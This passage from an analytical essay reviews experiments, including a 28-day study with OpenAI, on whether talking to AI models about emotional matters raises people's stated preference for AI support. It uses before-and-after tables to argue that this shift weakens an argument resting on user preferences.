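Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested more directly whether talking to an AI makes people prefer it. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI to discuss a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

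Participants' original choices, calculated here from the numbers in each group, put this gap in a different light:

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do so again. The comparison is rough because people were first asked about the conversation they were about to have, and later about future ones. But it suggests that the results are due more to meeting either partner than to a particular attraction to AI. Still, people who had originally wanted a human were more likely to choose AI after talking to an AI than after talking to a stranger.

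Some of them may have been learning what the AI was like. Those who talked to it rated its emotional support well above what they had expected (*d* = 0.91). People change their choices in much the same way when they try a new food and like it, and few would call that manipulation.

A longer study with OpenAI followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues.

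| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

This is the best evidence here that conversations with a model can change people's stated preferences. All three groups used ChatGPT every day, but only people who were free to discuss personal matters became clearly more willing to choose AI for such matters. Willingness to choose a human also fell significantly more in the personal group than in the non-personal group. The difference between the group that could discuss anything and the non-personal group was not statistically significant.

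The groups started from different levels, which the researchers adjusted for. The study enrolled 2,539 people, and those who disliked talking to ChatGPT may have been more likely to drop out. Shi and colleagues didn't observe whom participants turned to in daily life, so the results show a change in stated preference but not whether behaviour changed.

People who received more validation and empathy from ChatGPT were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after adjusting for their original preference and assigned topic. This correlation may not be causal, because people who were warming to the AI may have confided in it more and so received more sympathy. Shi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could encourage users who confide in it to contact other people too.

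The change may have been good for some participants, especially those with nobody else to talk to, but it still undermines premise 6. If a developer had asked the personal group on day 28 whether an assistant should discuss personal matters, they would probably have answered more favourably than on day 1, partly because the assistant had been doing so for a month.
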